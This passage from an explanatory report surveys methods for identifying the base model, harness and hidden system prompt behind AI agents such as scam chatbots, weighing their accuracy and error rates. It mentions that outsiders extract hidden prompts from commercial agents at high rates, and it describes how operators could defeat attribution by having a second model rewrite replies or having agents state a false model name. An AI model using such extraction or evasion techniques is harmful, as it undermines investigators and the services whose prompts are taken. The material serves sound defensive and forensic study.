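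AdaptPrint's figures come from three opening questions and three follow-ups. With only one opening question and its follow-up, accuracy was between 56% and 66%. Unusually long answers also caused errors. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 often wrote much more than the other models, even when continuing its own earlier text, and the extra length lowered its word-overlap score.

AdaptPrint's questions are much less conspicuous than LLMmap's. A filter for off-topic messages rejected 133 of LLMmap's 144 attempts, compared with 3 of AdaptPrint's 54. Another filter classified four of LLMmap's eight questions as attempts to bypass a model's safety training.

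Steps 2 and 3 don't need a live agent, so the investigator could try them on Lukas's chat by sending the volunteer's messages to each candidate. Using only these two steps, AdaptPrint was correct in 73.6% of cases. Lukas's chat would probably give worse results, because his replies are short and the volunteer didn't choose the messages for this purpose, whereas Li and colleagues had another model write questions that would lead to long, stable explanations.

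An operator might also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new examples. Li and colleagues tested AdaptPrint on two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B at six sampling settings each, and it identified the original model in 8 of the 12 cases.

*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one model descends from another. It swaps neighbouring letters in a few words of a question and measures how each model's answer changes. The same misspellings should change a descendant's answers in much the same way as its parent's.

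On a benchmark with 149 target models, SetPrint had an AUC of 0.776. Han and colleagues cite earlier results on the same benchmark of 0.661 for model equality testing and 0.632 for LLMmap. With 200 answers from each model, SetPrint identified 40% of descendants at a false positive rate of 1%. Tracing a modified model to its parent is therefore much harder than you would expect from results on unmodified models.

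### LLMmap on agents with tools

Many agents look things up before they reply, and the results change the text that an investigator sees. Siposova (2026), in *From Lab to Wild*, a study published by the security company Lasso, tested LLMmap on a customer-service chatbot, an email assistant and a research assistant. Each ran on 13 models in turn, for a total of 39 trials per set-up:

| Set-up | Exact model named | Exact model or right family |
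|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with no system prompt | 61.5% | 87.2% |
| Agent with its ordinary prompt and tools | 51.3% | 87.2% |
| Agent that replies only in German | 38.5% | 59.0% |
| Agent with a restrictive prompt | 17.9% | 48.7% |

The restrictive prompt told the model not to identify itself, to follow a rigid format, and to use a tool on every turn. Tools and an ordinary prompt alone made little difference. The fall from 61.5% to 51.3% is four cases out of 39, which could easily be chance. Even when LLMmap queried the models directly, accuracy was well below the published figures. The sample was small, and nearly half the models belonged to the Llama family, whose members are hard to tell apart.

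Siposova also asked a language-model agent to question the same applications and work out the model for itself. It was right 7.7% of the time with the ordinary prompts. Across both kinds of prompt, 86% of its guesses were Claude or GPT, although most of the targets were neither. The investigator should therefore be wary of pasting Dana's replies into a chatbot and asking which model wrote them.

### Naming the model from ordinary conversation

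White and colleagues avoid test questions altogether. Their detective agent, which runs on the small open model Qwen-4B-Instruct, discusses everyday subjects such as a customer complaint or a roommate's cleaning schedule. The target agents ran on six base models:

- GPT-4o-mini
- GPT-4.1-nano
- GPT-OSS-20B
- GPT-OSS-120B
- Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct
- Qwen-4B-Instruct, the same model as the detective

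With 40 system prompts and 70 topics, the experiment produced about 240,000 conversations, or roughly 1,000 for each combination of model and prompt. In the conversations used for the matching test, the target replied 4.8 times on average, about as often as Dana did.

The classifier is simple by current standards. It uses two kinds of feature, the first of which is TF-IDF, a weighted count of words and short character sequences. In its basic form, the weight of a word *w* in a conversation is

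$$\text{tfidf}(w) = n_w \times \ln\frac{N}{N_w}$$

Here $n_w$ is the number of times the word appears in the conversation, *N* is the number of conversations in the collection, and $N_w$ is the number that contain the word. If "the" appears in all 1,000 conversations, its weight is zero. If "absolutely" appears in only 50 of them, its weight is about 6 in a conversation that uses it twice. Character sequences also reflect habits in spelling and punctuation.

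The other features describe style, such as the average length of words and sentences, the frequency of dashes and exclamation marks, the share of contractions, and the variety of vocabulary. The text of the paper gives the number of these features as 29, but its tables list 31.

Suppose Dana writes, "Aww, that's so kind of you! How was your day?" The reply has ten words and one exclamation mark, a rate of 10 per 100 words. Its sentences average five words. A second exclamation mark would double the rate, so these measurements are unreliable for a single short message and more useful over several replies.

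Ridge regression then learns a weight for each feature. For one candidate model, let $y_i$ be 1 if that model produced conversation *i* and −1 if another did. With $x_i$ for the conversation's features, the method chooses weights *w* that minimise

$$\sum_i \left(y_i - w \cdot x_i\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The second term keeps the weights small so that the classifier doesn't rely too much on a few rare words. After fitting weights for all six models, the classifier assigns a new conversation to the model with the highest score.

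The classifier was correct about 98% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing among six models. Its most notable error was confusing the two GPT-OSS models, which come from the same developer and differ mainly in size. It assigned 5% of the GPT-OSS-20B conversations to GPT-OSS-120B, so White and colleagues report its accuracy on this pair as 95%.

This is strong evidence that a few turns of normal conversation can reveal the base model, but the test conditions were favourable. White and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, training on four-fifths of the conversations and testing on the rest, in rotation. For matching, they kept some system prompts out of training. If they assigned the conversations to the five groups at random, the attribution classifier was trained on examples of each model with the same prompts and topics as in the test, whereas Dana's prompt would be new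 to it. All the agents also used the same temperature and reply-length limit, and an operator might change either.

Rewriting could also make the base model harder to identify. White and colleagues cite an earlier attribution study that found its own method was not robust to paraphrasing. If Dana's operator has a second model rewrite each reply, a classifier based on words and punctuation may identify the second model instead.

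### When the right model is not on the list

White and colleagues' classifier can only name one of six models. If Dana runs on a model outside that list, such as Claude, Gemini or a newer GPT model, the classifier will still name one of the six, and its answer will look no different from a correct one. Researchers call this a closed-set test because the list of candidates is fixed and is assumed to include the right model.

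Suppose 60% of scam bots run on one of the six known models, and the classifier identifies those correctly 98% of the time. It gets all the others wrong, so about 59% of its answers are correct. Measuring its accuracy on the six models more precisely would not reveal this problem.

White and colleagues don't report testing attribution on an unknown base model. They trained on three base models and tested on the other three, but only for matching. They didn't try to name the models behind the airline chatbots and scam accounts in their real-world tests, because nobody outside those operations knew the right answers.

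A longer list of models helps, but someone has to maintain it. Adding a seventh model on the same scale would require another 40,000 conversations, though fewer might be enough. One version of LLMmap makes this easier by turning a set of answers into a vector, a list of numbers used as the model's signature. Pasquini and colleagues trained it to give similar signatures to answers from the same model, whatever the system prompt. Adding a new model then only requires storing its signature. Siposova reports that this version was about 81% accurate in the original tests.

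A classifier also needs a way to return "none of these". AdaptPrint names a model only if its score is clearly higher than the runner-up's. Li and colleagues tested this by removing the true model from the list. Requiring a larger gap rejected more of the unknown models, but also more correct answers about known ones.

LLMmap uses a separate classifier to recognise unfamiliar models, based on how far an agent's signature is from all the stored ones. According to Siposova, it was about 82% accurate.

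In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) show how large the difference between known and unknown targets can be. They try to identify a model together with its settings, including its temperature and system prompt. To do this, they ask the model for a random sequence of two words, such as "car" and "sun", and look for patterns in the result, since language models are bad at being random.

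With 32 requests, FLIPS identified the correct configuration 77% of the time from a list of 237, based on 25 models. When 10% of the configurations were missing from the list, it labelled only 41% of the missing ones as "unseen", and only 23% of its "unseen" labels were correct.

At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 agents were unknown, FLIPS would correctly report 41 of them as unseen and misidentify the other 59 as known agents. It would also wrongly report about 137 of the 900 known agents as unseen. Recognising an unknown base model may be easier, because an unseen configuration can be a known base model with a new prompt.

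Confidence scores do not reliably show whether an answer is right. In Siposova's tests, LLMmap's correct answers usually had a clear lead over the runner-up when the agents had ordinary prompts. With the German and restrictive prompts, the lead no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones, even though all 13 models were on LLMmap's list.

Before running a classifier on Dana's replies, the investigator could train it without text from a few known models, then measure how often it confidently attributes their text to another model. The result would still be only a rough guide to how the classifier behaves on models nobody thought to include.

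### Evidence from what an agent does

Some agents leave no readable replies. If a criminal uses an agent to break into computers, the defender sees network requests and typed commands but not the conversation between the model and its harness. In one case, security researchers at Palo Alto Networks identified both the model, DeepSeek, and the harness, Hermes Agent, but only because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files.

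Trace, a 2026 method, identifies the model family behind an attacking agent using only the commands the agent types on a honeypot, a decoy computer that defenders set up to record attacks. Pasquini and colleagues report in *Say Shibboleth* that Trace was correct in 98% of sessions.

The list contained seven models, each from a different family, and every session came from the same hacking exercise. The result therefore shows that model families approach that exercise differently, but not whether Trace can tell apart two versions of one model or would work on another kind of attack.

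Pasquini and colleagues' own system, Shibboleth, also uses decoy services, but designs them so that an agent has to provide more informative input in the course of its work. They measure how informative a step is by the average total variation distance, the same quantity that limits text detectors, between the inputs of two different attackers:

$$\delta(g) = \mathbb{E}_{c \neq c'}\left[\text{TV}\big(g(A_c),\, g(A_{c'})\big)\right]$$

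Here *g* is a step, such as loading a page or filling in a form, and $A_c$ is an attacker with a particular model and harness. Almost every agent loads a page the same way, so δ is close to 0. When agents have to describe a change in their own words, their descriptions differ more, so δ is higher.

Shibboleth collects three kinds of evidence. First, some services ask the connecting software which model it uses, and many agents answer truthfully. Second, agents write short texts for the service, and a classifier compares these with texts from known models. Third, the harness may hide passwords from the model, stop a slow command after a set time, or send several requests at once, and the defender can infer such behaviour from the requests that follow.

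The combined method identified the correct model out of 15 candidates about 90% of the time. This is a harder test than Trace's, because Pasquini and colleagues tested the text classifiers on harnesses or types of task absent from the training data. But the figure includes cases in which the agent stated its model, so it overstates how accurately writing style alone identifies the model.

To separate the effect of stated names from that of writing style, Pasquini and colleagues told six of the models to give a false name. The stated names became much less useful, as expected, but the agents' writing still helped to identify the models. The text classifier always chooses the closest known model, so it misidentifies unknown models, as White and colleagues' classifier does. An agent that truthfully states its model's name can reveal a model that isn't on the classifier's list.

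In a separate experiment with four harnesses, Shibboleth identified the correct one in 92% of runs. It rules out harnesses that couldn't have behaved as observed, then uses other evidence if more than one remains. Neither LLMmap nor White and colleagues' classifier is designed to identify the harness.

Websites record similar evidence. Pasquini and colleagues cite a study in which Lugoloobi and colleagues identified which of 14 candidate models was behind a browsing agent from its actions and timing on a site. The investigator has no such evidence for Dana or Lukas, because the volunteers saved what the accounts wrote but not the commands or requests behind it.

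## Telling whether two conversations come from the same agent

If Dana and Lukas both run on GPT-4o-mini, the investigator still has to compare their system prompts. A prompt is much harder to identify than a base model because nobody has a complete list of possible prompts.

### Why system prompts resist attribution

An operator has a limited choice of base models but can write any prompt and change it in minutes. White and colleagues needed about 1,000 labelled conversations for each combination of model and prompt. They had to know the prompt to label the conversations, and the investigator doesn't know it.

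Even the public prompts would be too many to cover. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) studied 407 prompts, most of them leaked or reconstructed, from 62 companies. Covering all 407 on six base models would take about 2.4 million conversations, and the results would soon be out of date. Anthropic's published prompts for its Sonnet models went through 12 releases in under two years, with about 1,300 words added or removed each time.

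White and colleagues tried attribution anyway on 20 short prompts written by GPT-5.2, each describing a manner such as concise, cheerful or Socratic. They used a classifier based on word and character counts, and a small language model fine-tuned for the task. These are the shares of conversations for which each named the right prompt:

| Base model of the agent | Two candidate prompts, word counts | Twenty candidates, word counts | Twenty candidates, fine-tuned model |
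|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 97.1% | 55% | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.4% | 51% | 63% |
| Qwen-4B-Instruct | 91.4% | 37% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.9% | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79.3% | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.5% | 20% | 4% |

With two candidates, the average over all six models is 87%. The paper's text mistakenly gives Qwen's figure, 91.4%, as the average. With twenty candidates, guessing would be right 5% of the time, so the fine-tuned classifier learned nothing useful about the last three models. White and colleagues attribute the differences to how strongly each model responds to its instructions. If Dana runs on Llama, an investigator with a list of twenty prompts that includes hers could still be wrong four times out of five.

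Similar prompts are harder to tell apart. White and colleagues made four variants of five of the prompts: two paraphrases, a summary of at most two sentences, and a version with only the first and last sentences. The classifier distinguished a summary from its original nearly 99% of the time, but was less than 80% accurate on the paraphrases and the cut-down versions. Length can't explain the gap, because the cut-down prompts are as short as the summaries. One visible difference is that the summaries drop the opening "You are a friendly, conversational assistant" and contain only orders.

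This weakness could help the investigator. If one operator gave Dana and Lukas slightly different wordings of the same prompt, they would count as two agents by definition, but a test that mistook them for one would correctly point to a single operator.

### Comparing two chats directly

White and colleagues' matching method does without a list of candidates. It works as follows:

1. Take two conversations on the same topic, such as two requests for a refund.
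2. Delete the detective's messages and keep the target's replies.
3. Cut each conversation to its first three turns, because the network can process only 512 tokens.
4. Give both sets of replies to one neural network, which returns a probability that they came from the same agent.
5. Report a match if the probability is above a chosen threshold.

The network is a cross-encoder, which processes both texts together and can compare a phrase in one with a phrase in the other. A bi-encoder separately turns each text into a list of numbers and then compares the lists.

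The network was trained on 75,600 pairs of conversations labelled "same" or "different". It doesn't have to identify specific agents, so it can learn features that also apply to new ones. For example, it might learn to compare whether both sets of replies begin with sympathy or end with a question. Pairing the conversations by topic keeps the network from relying on differences in subject.

White and colleagues used 15 prompts for training and tested the network on 5 others. In every "different" test pair, the two agents had the same base model, so recognising the model didn't help. These are the AUCs for a single pair of conversations:

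| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Overlap of word sequences | 0.590 |
| Model equality testing | 0.604 |
| Best classifier using word sequences | 0.680 |
| Best bi-encoder | 0.752 |
| Best cross-encoder | 0.768 |

The bi-encoder is almost as good as the cross-encoder and would need much less compute for a large collection. With 100 chats, for example, it processes each chat once, while the cross-encoder processes all 4,950 pairs.

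Model equality testing did poorly because it needs many repeated answers, and it had only one chat from each agent. With enough answers, it becomes too sensitive. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that adding a system message containing only a space changed the test's verdict on three of five open models. The investigator needs a test that detects the effect of Dana's instructions but ignores a stray space.

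An AUC of 0.768 still means many errors. At the threshold White and colleagues used for their main accuracy figures, the cross-encoder caught 75% of the same-agent pairs but also wrongly linked 39% of the different-agent pairs, a rate calculated from those figures.

The test prompts may not resemble a scammer's. If White and colleagues followed the order in their appendix, the five prompts describe a diplomat, a motivational coach, a reflective adviser, a playful helper and an assistant that copies the user's tone. The last would be hard for anyone to recognise by tone. Dana's prompt presumably includes a life story and a secret aim, which none of the five has, so her replies may contain more to match.

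### What more conversations add

If both agents keep answering, the investigator can hold many conversations with each, pair them up and let every pair vote "same" or "different". More conversations raise the AUC. This table also shows the error rates at thresholds chosen to keep false links below 10%:

| Conversations per agent | AUC | Same-agent pairs caught | Different-agent pairs wrongly linked |
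|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 36.7% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 32.2% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 36.7% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 0.91 | 55.8% | 5.1% |
| 50 | 0.94 | 76.1% | 7.3% |

With three conversations, no threshold meets the limit. Even a unanimous vote wrongly links 14% of different agents.

A simple majority vote doesn't work well, however many conversations are used. Going from 1 conversation to 50 raises the share of same-agent pairs caught from 75% to 99%, but the share of different-agent pairs wrongly linked stays at about 40%. If the votes were independent and each had a 39% chance of being wrong, a majority of 50 would be wrong only about 4% of the time. The errors must therefore be systematic. Some pairs of prompts consistently produce chats that look alike, so further conversations repeat the mistake. White and colleagues had to require at least 36 "same" votes out of 50 to reduce the false links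 to 7.3%.

Now suppose the investigator has 50 conversations from each of about 45 accounts, or 2,250 in all. The accounts make roughly 1,000 pairs, and suppose that 10 of those pairs really share an agent:

| | Pairs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent | 10 | about 8 |
| Different agents | 990 | about 72 |

Nine out of ten flags are wrong, so in this example matching would be a poor way to group accounts into scam campaigns, a use White and colleagues suggest for investigators. Each account would have three or four links on average. If the false links were spread fairly evenly, following links from account to account would put nearly all 45 accounts into a single campaign.

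The paper also reports two better sets of error rates for 50 conversations. In the first, 89.9% of same-agent pairs are caught and 0.96% of different-agent pairs are wrongly linked, which would mean about 9 true links and 9 or 10 false ones. In the second, the rates are 96.2% and 4.8%, which would mean about 10 true links and 48 false ones. Rates this good would normally go with an AUC above 0.94, so they may come from another way of combining the scores. The investigator would be wise to plan with the worse figures.

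Even on those figures, a flag multiplies the odds of a match by about ten, so the test is useful for choosing which 80 pairs to examine first, for instance by comparing payment addresses.

The test is better suited to checking a service for unannounced changes. A customer can hold 50 conversations with a chatbot in March and another 50 in April, then test whether the two sets come from the same agent. This takes one comparison instead of a thousand, so there are fewer chances for a false result.

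Lukas left only one chat. The investigator could hold 50 conversations with Dana, but would have to compare them all with the same five replies. Anything unusual about those replies would affect every vote.

### Early replies and rewritten ones

White and colleagues tested which part of a conversation best identifies an agent, using GPT-4.1-nano as the target. The first turn alone gave an AUC of 0.69, the second 0.62 and the third 0.61. The first two together gave 0.82. All three gave 0.87, well above the overall figure of 0.768, probably because GPT-4.1-nano follows its prompt so closely.

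Later replies were less useful. In conversations of 24 turns, the opening three turns had an AUC of 0.88, while three-turn extracts that went beyond the sixth turn averaged 0.77. Combining those later extracts by vote raised the AUC to 0.82. One possible reason is that an agent's wording depends more and more on what both sides have already written. It therefore helps if volunteers save a chat from the first message. Lukas has only five replies, but they come from the start of the chat.

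Changing the temperature or removing punctuation lowered the AUC by less than 0.03, so an operator gains little from either. Testing on unfamiliar topics and using another model as the detective had similarly small effects.

Having a second model rewrite every reply lowered the AUC more, by about 0.10. With ten pairs of conversations, the AUC returned to 0.94. But that result is also for GPT-4.1-nano, and rewritten replies from Llama would probably be much harder to match. The rewriting model, GPT-4o-mini, also had instructions to preserve the meaning and facts of each message. White and colleagues suspect that the network relies mainly on content and tone, and an operator who wanted to hide could tell the second model to change the tone as well.

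### Tests on airline assistants and scam accounts

White and colleagues also tried the method on real services. They held 50 conversations with each of five airlines' public chat assistants and replaced the airlines' names with "the airline". In a separate version, they also swapped destinations, airport codes and currencies so that a destination such as Lisbon couldn't reveal the company.

The AUC on the anonymised conversations was 0.927, higher than in the main test, but the task was easier. Two airlines' assistants may have different base models, tools and baggage rules as well as different prompts. There were also only five assistants, and White and colleagues built all 1,800 test pairs from the same 250 conversations and warn against treating the pairs as independent.

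The scammer test is closer to the investigator's problem. Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) collected its conversations for *Victim as a Service* using a system called Chatterbox. Chatterbox runs invented victims on social networks, waits for strangers to make contact, and uses a language model to keep the conversation going. In one case, a self-described Ukrainian beautician complimented a victim's posts, moved the chat to WhatsApp after five days, and eventually pressed the victim to install a trading app.

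White and colleagues took 471 pairs of conversations from this collection, where the same account had contacted the victims in both conversations of a pair. They made 471 different-account pairs by swapping the second conversations between pairs from the same platform. Every conversation therefore appears equally often in both groups, and the network can't succeed by recognising a platform or a particular chat.

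They also randomised personal names and removed messages that appeared in both conversations of a pair. Scammers often paste the same opening lines, so there were 3,513 exact copies and 221 near-copies. The AUC was 0.96 with the repeated messages and 0.81 without them. The paper's list of contributions gives 0.87, but none of its tables contains that figure, so 0.81 is the more reliable figure.

Repeated messages are still good evidence. If Dana and Lukas had sent the same odd sentence word for word, the investigator would want to know, but an ordinary text search would find it. The 0.81 measures what the network adds to such a search.

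It is less clear what the network was matching. Spokoyny and colleagues cite evidence that trafficked people are forced to do much of the work behind these scams. Many of the accounts may therefore have had a person typing, with no base model or system prompt. In those cases, the test would measure whether the same worker, or workers trained on the same script, wrote both chats.

The labels could also treat two accounts as separate when the same group ran both, in which case the test would count a correct link between them as an error. The result is encouraging for linking scam accounts, but it is weak evidence that the method can match hidden prompts outside the laboratory.

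### From a shared prompt to a shared operator

Even if the test is right that two accounts have the same prompt and base model, different groups may run them, because people copy prompts. Patsakis and colleagues broke prompts for commercial coding assistants into five-word sequences and found that 54% of those in RooCode's prompt also appeared in Cline's, as did 50% of those in the prompt for Tencent's CodeBuddy. RooCode is an open-source offshoot of Cline, so its overlap is unsurprising. But CodeBuddy belongs to a different company, and the sentence in its prompt that states its identity matches Cline's except for the name.

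Prompts are sometimes copied without permission. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders can get many commercial agents to reveal their hidden prompts, with success rates above 80%. They can then use those prompts elsewhere for free. If a criminal sold one scam prompt to twenty gangs, all twenty would look like a single organisation.

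The opposite mistake seems more likely for Dana and Lukas. Even if one gang runs both, it has probably written one prompt for the lonely nurse and another for the job offer. A perfect matching test would correctly report two different agents, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that two gangs were involved. The test could find the connection only if the prompts shared a lot of text, such as a template with a different story filled in. Similarly, if the operator rewrites Dana's prompt in June, her June chats may look like a different agent's.

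A match therefore supports a link between operators only if the prompt is unlikely to have spread. Almost anyone could be using a stock customer-service prompt. A common source becomes much more likely if the matching chats also share an unusual detail that no public script contains, such as the same invented uncle with the same employer, though that detail would be evidence even without the network.

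### Testing for a prompt already in hand

The investigator's task would be easier with a copy of the prompt. Suppose the police seize a laptop containing instructions for playing a warm, slightly lonely nurse. They can then test whether Dana is using those instructions. Researchers call this kind of test prompt membership inference.

Levin and colleagues proposed a test for this in 2025 under the name Prompt Detective. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, describe how it works:

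1. Put the same questions to the suspect agent and to a copy running the known prompt, and collect several answers to each question from both.
2. Use a text-embedding model to turn every answer into a vector.
3. Average the vectors on each side and measure the cosine similarity between the two averages.
4. As in model equality testing, divide the answers at random into two new groups many times, here separately for each question, and count how often the similarity is as low as the real one.

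With $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ for the averages, *N* for the number of random divisions and $s^*$ for the similarity after each one,

$$s = \frac{\mu_1 \cdot \mu_2}{\lVert\mu_1\rVert\,\lVert\mu_2\rVert}, \qquad p = \frac{\text{number of divisions with } s^* \le s}{N}$$

If 12 of 1,000 random divisions give a similarity as low as the real one, *p* is 0.012. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so we conclude that the prompts differ.

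A high *p* means only that the test found no difference. The test can show that Dana isn't using the seized prompt, but it can't prove that she is. The copy also has to run on Dana's base model, or a difference between the models could look like a difference between prompts.

Kröger and Barkett used the test to look for political or religious bias added to a chatbot's instructions. On Grok 4, they compared the published prompt with a version rewritten to favour conservative Christian views. The test flagged all 37 comparisons in which the prompt had changed and none of the 13 in which it hadn't. It was almost as accurate on shorter prompts that told other models to believe a conspiracy theory without mentioning it.

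This sensitivity is a drawback for the police. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a prompt can change the answers enough for the test to detect a difference. If Dana's operator had corrected a few spelling mistakes since the police made their copy, the test might report a different prompt.

Chen and colleagues designed a more forgiving test for companies that suspect a competitor of stealing their prompt. It measures whether the suspect's answers are closer to those of the known prompt than an unrelated prompt's answers are. For question *k*, the score is

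$$\delta_k = \cos(\mu_k, \mu_k^{\text{suspect}}) - \cos(\mu_k, \mu_k^{\text{unrelated}})$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average vector of the known prompt's answers. The unrelated prompt has to come from the same field, such as one for another medical assistant with a different job, so that a shared subject doesn't look like a copied prompt. If more than half the questions have a positive score, the test reports a copy.

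Chen and colleagues tested reworded copies of prompts on four families of models. The AUC for a single question was 0.876 when the original and the copy ran on the same model, and 0.725 when they ran on different ones. They calculated that a vote over 25 questions would detect a copy more than 99.9% of the time. But the calculation assumes that errors on different questions are independent, and that assumption failed badly when White and colleagues used votes in a similar task.

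The investigator should ask Dana for advice or a story instead of a fact. The prompt explained only 1.7% of the variation in answers to general-knowledge questions with a standard answer, compared with 43% for school mathematics problems, where the answers include the working.

A one-sentence instruction can also defeat this test. When Chen and colleagues added a sentence asking for a formal academic tone, the AUC on a task with short answers fell from 0.978 to 0.547, though it hardly changed on the general-knowledge questions. They also found that copies were hard to recognise across models when answers had fewer than about 50 tokens, and many chat messages are shorter than that.

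Lukas can't answer 25 new questions. The police could instead run the seized prompt on a likely base model, send it the volunteer's messages to Lukas, and use White and colleagues' network to compare the new replies with the saved ones. They could repeat this as often as they liked, but they would still have only one real conversation with Lukas.

### The risk to ordinary users

The same method could expose people who have done nothing wrong. Many people give an assistant personal instructions about their work, their beliefs or the way they like to write. If someone used such an assistant to post under her own name and under a pseudonym, the two sets of posts could be similar enough for a stranger to connect them without knowing her instructions.

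White and colleagues recognise this danger. They want investigators to restrict the method to public commercial services and large malicious operations, to remove personal information before storing or analysing any text, and to stop questioning an agent as soon as its replies reveal someone's private history. They also want investigators to record why they chose each target.

These rules depend on the good faith of whoever runs the test. Some of them apply only to live questioning, but someone can compare saved posts without contacting the agent, and the target would never find out. An employer or a government could search thousands of accounts this way, and at the error rates above, most of the people it linked would have no connection with each other.

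## Why text detection does not identify an agent

The investigator could run every detector described so far on Dana's and Lukas's replies, get the right answer each time, and still not know whether one agent wrote both chats. The case for treating identification as a separate problem rests on these points:

1. A perfect detector gives every bot the same answer.
2. Likelihood scores need some model's probabilities and leave out the agent's hidden prompt.
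3. A watermark test needs the company's key, and a positive result points only to the company.
4. A detector sorts a finished passage into one of two classes. An investigator can often steer the conversation, but faces an open-ended list of agents.

All of this is true of the methods in ordinary use, but the points about likelihoods and watermarks have important exceptions.

### What a correct detection leaves open

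Let *D* be the result "a machine wrote both chats". By Bayes' rule, it changes the odds of a match as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{same}\mid D)}{P(\text{different}\mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{same})}{P(\text{different})}\times\frac{P(D\mid\text{same})}{P(D\mid\text{different})}$$

Suppose 80% of suspicious accounts are bots. If Dana and Lukas have the same author, there is an 80% chance that both are bots. If they are unrelated, the chance is 64%. Learning that both are bots therefore multiplies the odds that they have the same author by only 1.25, because it rules out pairs of a bot and a person. Once the investigator knows that both are bots, a better detector provides no further evidence. A flag from White and colleagues' matching test would still multiply the odds by about four, even with one chat from each agent.

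Real detectors return a score, which contains slightly more information than a verdict. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) used scores from Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars to identify which of five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral or Llama) had written a text. Each detector's scores gave the right family about 45% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. On new subjects and newer versions of the models, accuracy fell to about 32%.

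The hidden prompt also matters differently for each problem. In detection, it is a nuisance that generic text can partly replace. When Bao and colleagues used GPT-4 as the scoring model for Glimpse, accuracy rose from 0.73 with no prompt to 0.97 with the best of a few handwritten ones. *Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026), by a separate team, Bao, Ren and colleagues, places the same opening before every passage, telling the scoring model that it is an assistant and wrote the text for a user. Their detector, EchoPrompt, otherwise makes the same comparison as the implicit-reward method. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected an average of 82% of machine texts, compared with 73% for that method.

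That opening fits Dana and Lukas equally well, so it can't help to tell them apart. Matching requires evidence of the particular instructions that a generic opening replaces. The investigator also lacks the sampling settings. Taguchi and colleagues expect an unknown temperature or repetition penalty to distort likelihoods much as an unknown prompt does.

Steering helps detection a little, because the investigator can ask Dana for a longer reply. It helps matching more, because the investigator can get both agents to discuss the same subject. Some researchers test groups of texts instead of single passages. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) tests whether most of a set of computer programs came from one target model, using the probability of each program under that model. This is attribution with a single candidate model, and it requires access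 to that model's probabilities.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Question it answers | Needed from the generator | Needed to test | What the result identifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood detectors | Did a machine write this passage? | Nothing, if a substitute model does the scoring | A scoring model | Human or machine |
| Trained detectors | Did a machine write this passage? | Sample texts for training | The trained network | Human or machine, sometimes the machine's share |
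| Yes-or-no watermarks | Does this text carry this company's mark? | A mark added during generation | The company's key or its help | The company |
| Multi-bit and multi-user watermarks | Which model or account produced this text? | A message added during generation | The keys and usually a longer text | A model or an account |
| Likelihood comparison | Which listed source fits this text best? | Probabilities or sample texts from each candidate | The candidate models, or a model trained on their texts | A model, family or prompt on the list |
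| Base-model attribution | Which listed model runs this agent? | Labelled answers from each candidate | A saved chat or live answers | A model on the list |
| Tests for a known prompt | Is the agent using this prompt? | Live answers | The prompt and the likely base model | A difference, or no difference found |
| Matching | Do two chats come from the same agent? | At least one chat from each agent | A network trained on other agents | Same or different, without a name |

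### Choosing a source by likelihood

An investigator can identify a source by comparing a passage's likelihood under several models. In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) had four open models write 300-token texts from the openings of news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, then compared each text's log-perplexity under all four. The test wrongly attributed at most 2% of texts to the model being checked. It missed at most 4% of that model's own texts, except for Llama 3, where it missed 14% on news and 10% on Wikipedia. The four models also included Llama 2, which is closely related to Llama 3.

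Radvand and colleagues show that a tester without access to a candidate model's probabilities can estimate them by sampling the next token many times at each position. A thousand samples per position worked nearly as well as exact probabilities in most settings. For Dana's 200 tokens, that would take 200,000 requests to each candidate, through an interface that lets the tester supply the start of the reply.

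Their formulas include the prompt, however, and in their experiments the scoring model could see the opening that served as one. Dana's prompt is hidden. If *s* is the prompt and $g_M$ is the amount by which it raises the text's log-likelihood under model *M*, then

$$\log\frac{p_A(x\mid s)}{p_B(x\mid s)} = \log\frac{p_A(x)}{p_B(x)} + g_A - g_B$$

Here is an invented case in which Dana runs on model B:

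| Log-likelihood of Dana's replies | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the prompt | −520 | −538 | 18 |
| Change due to the prompt | +23 | +48 | −25 |
| With the prompt | −497 | −490 | −7 |

Without the prompt, the replies are about 66 million times more probable under A than under B, so the investigator would confidently choose the wrong model. Including the prompt raises the replies' natural log-probability more under B than under A, because B wrote them while following it. If the increase were equal, the gap would stay at 18. Ten words that each gain 2.5 under B and nothing under A would account for the whole difference between the two increases, and "ward" in the nurse example gained that much.

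Such reversals are probably uncommon between model families. Ko and colleagues' own method, ATLAS, learns from sample texts and doesn't need the source models' probabilities. It starts with one open model and trains a small set of extra weights for each family, producing a version of the model that predicts that family's writing. ATLAS attributes a new passage to the family whose version predicts its tokens best. It limits how much each token can contribute, so a few words like "ward" can't determine the result. In one comparison, this limit raised accuracy on newer model versions from 78% to 83%.

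Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS on passages of roughly 90 to 220 words, similar to Dana's five replies together:

| Test texts | Correct family |
|---|---|
| Familiar subjects, same model versions | 99.7% |
| New subjects, with a persona in the system prompt | 98.0% |
| Familiar subjects, newer model versions | 84.3% |
| New subjects and personas, newer model versions | 74.3% |

The personas alone hurt detection little, although they were attached to tasks such as writing patents, which leave less room for a life story than Dana's chat does. Newer model versions hurt detection much more.

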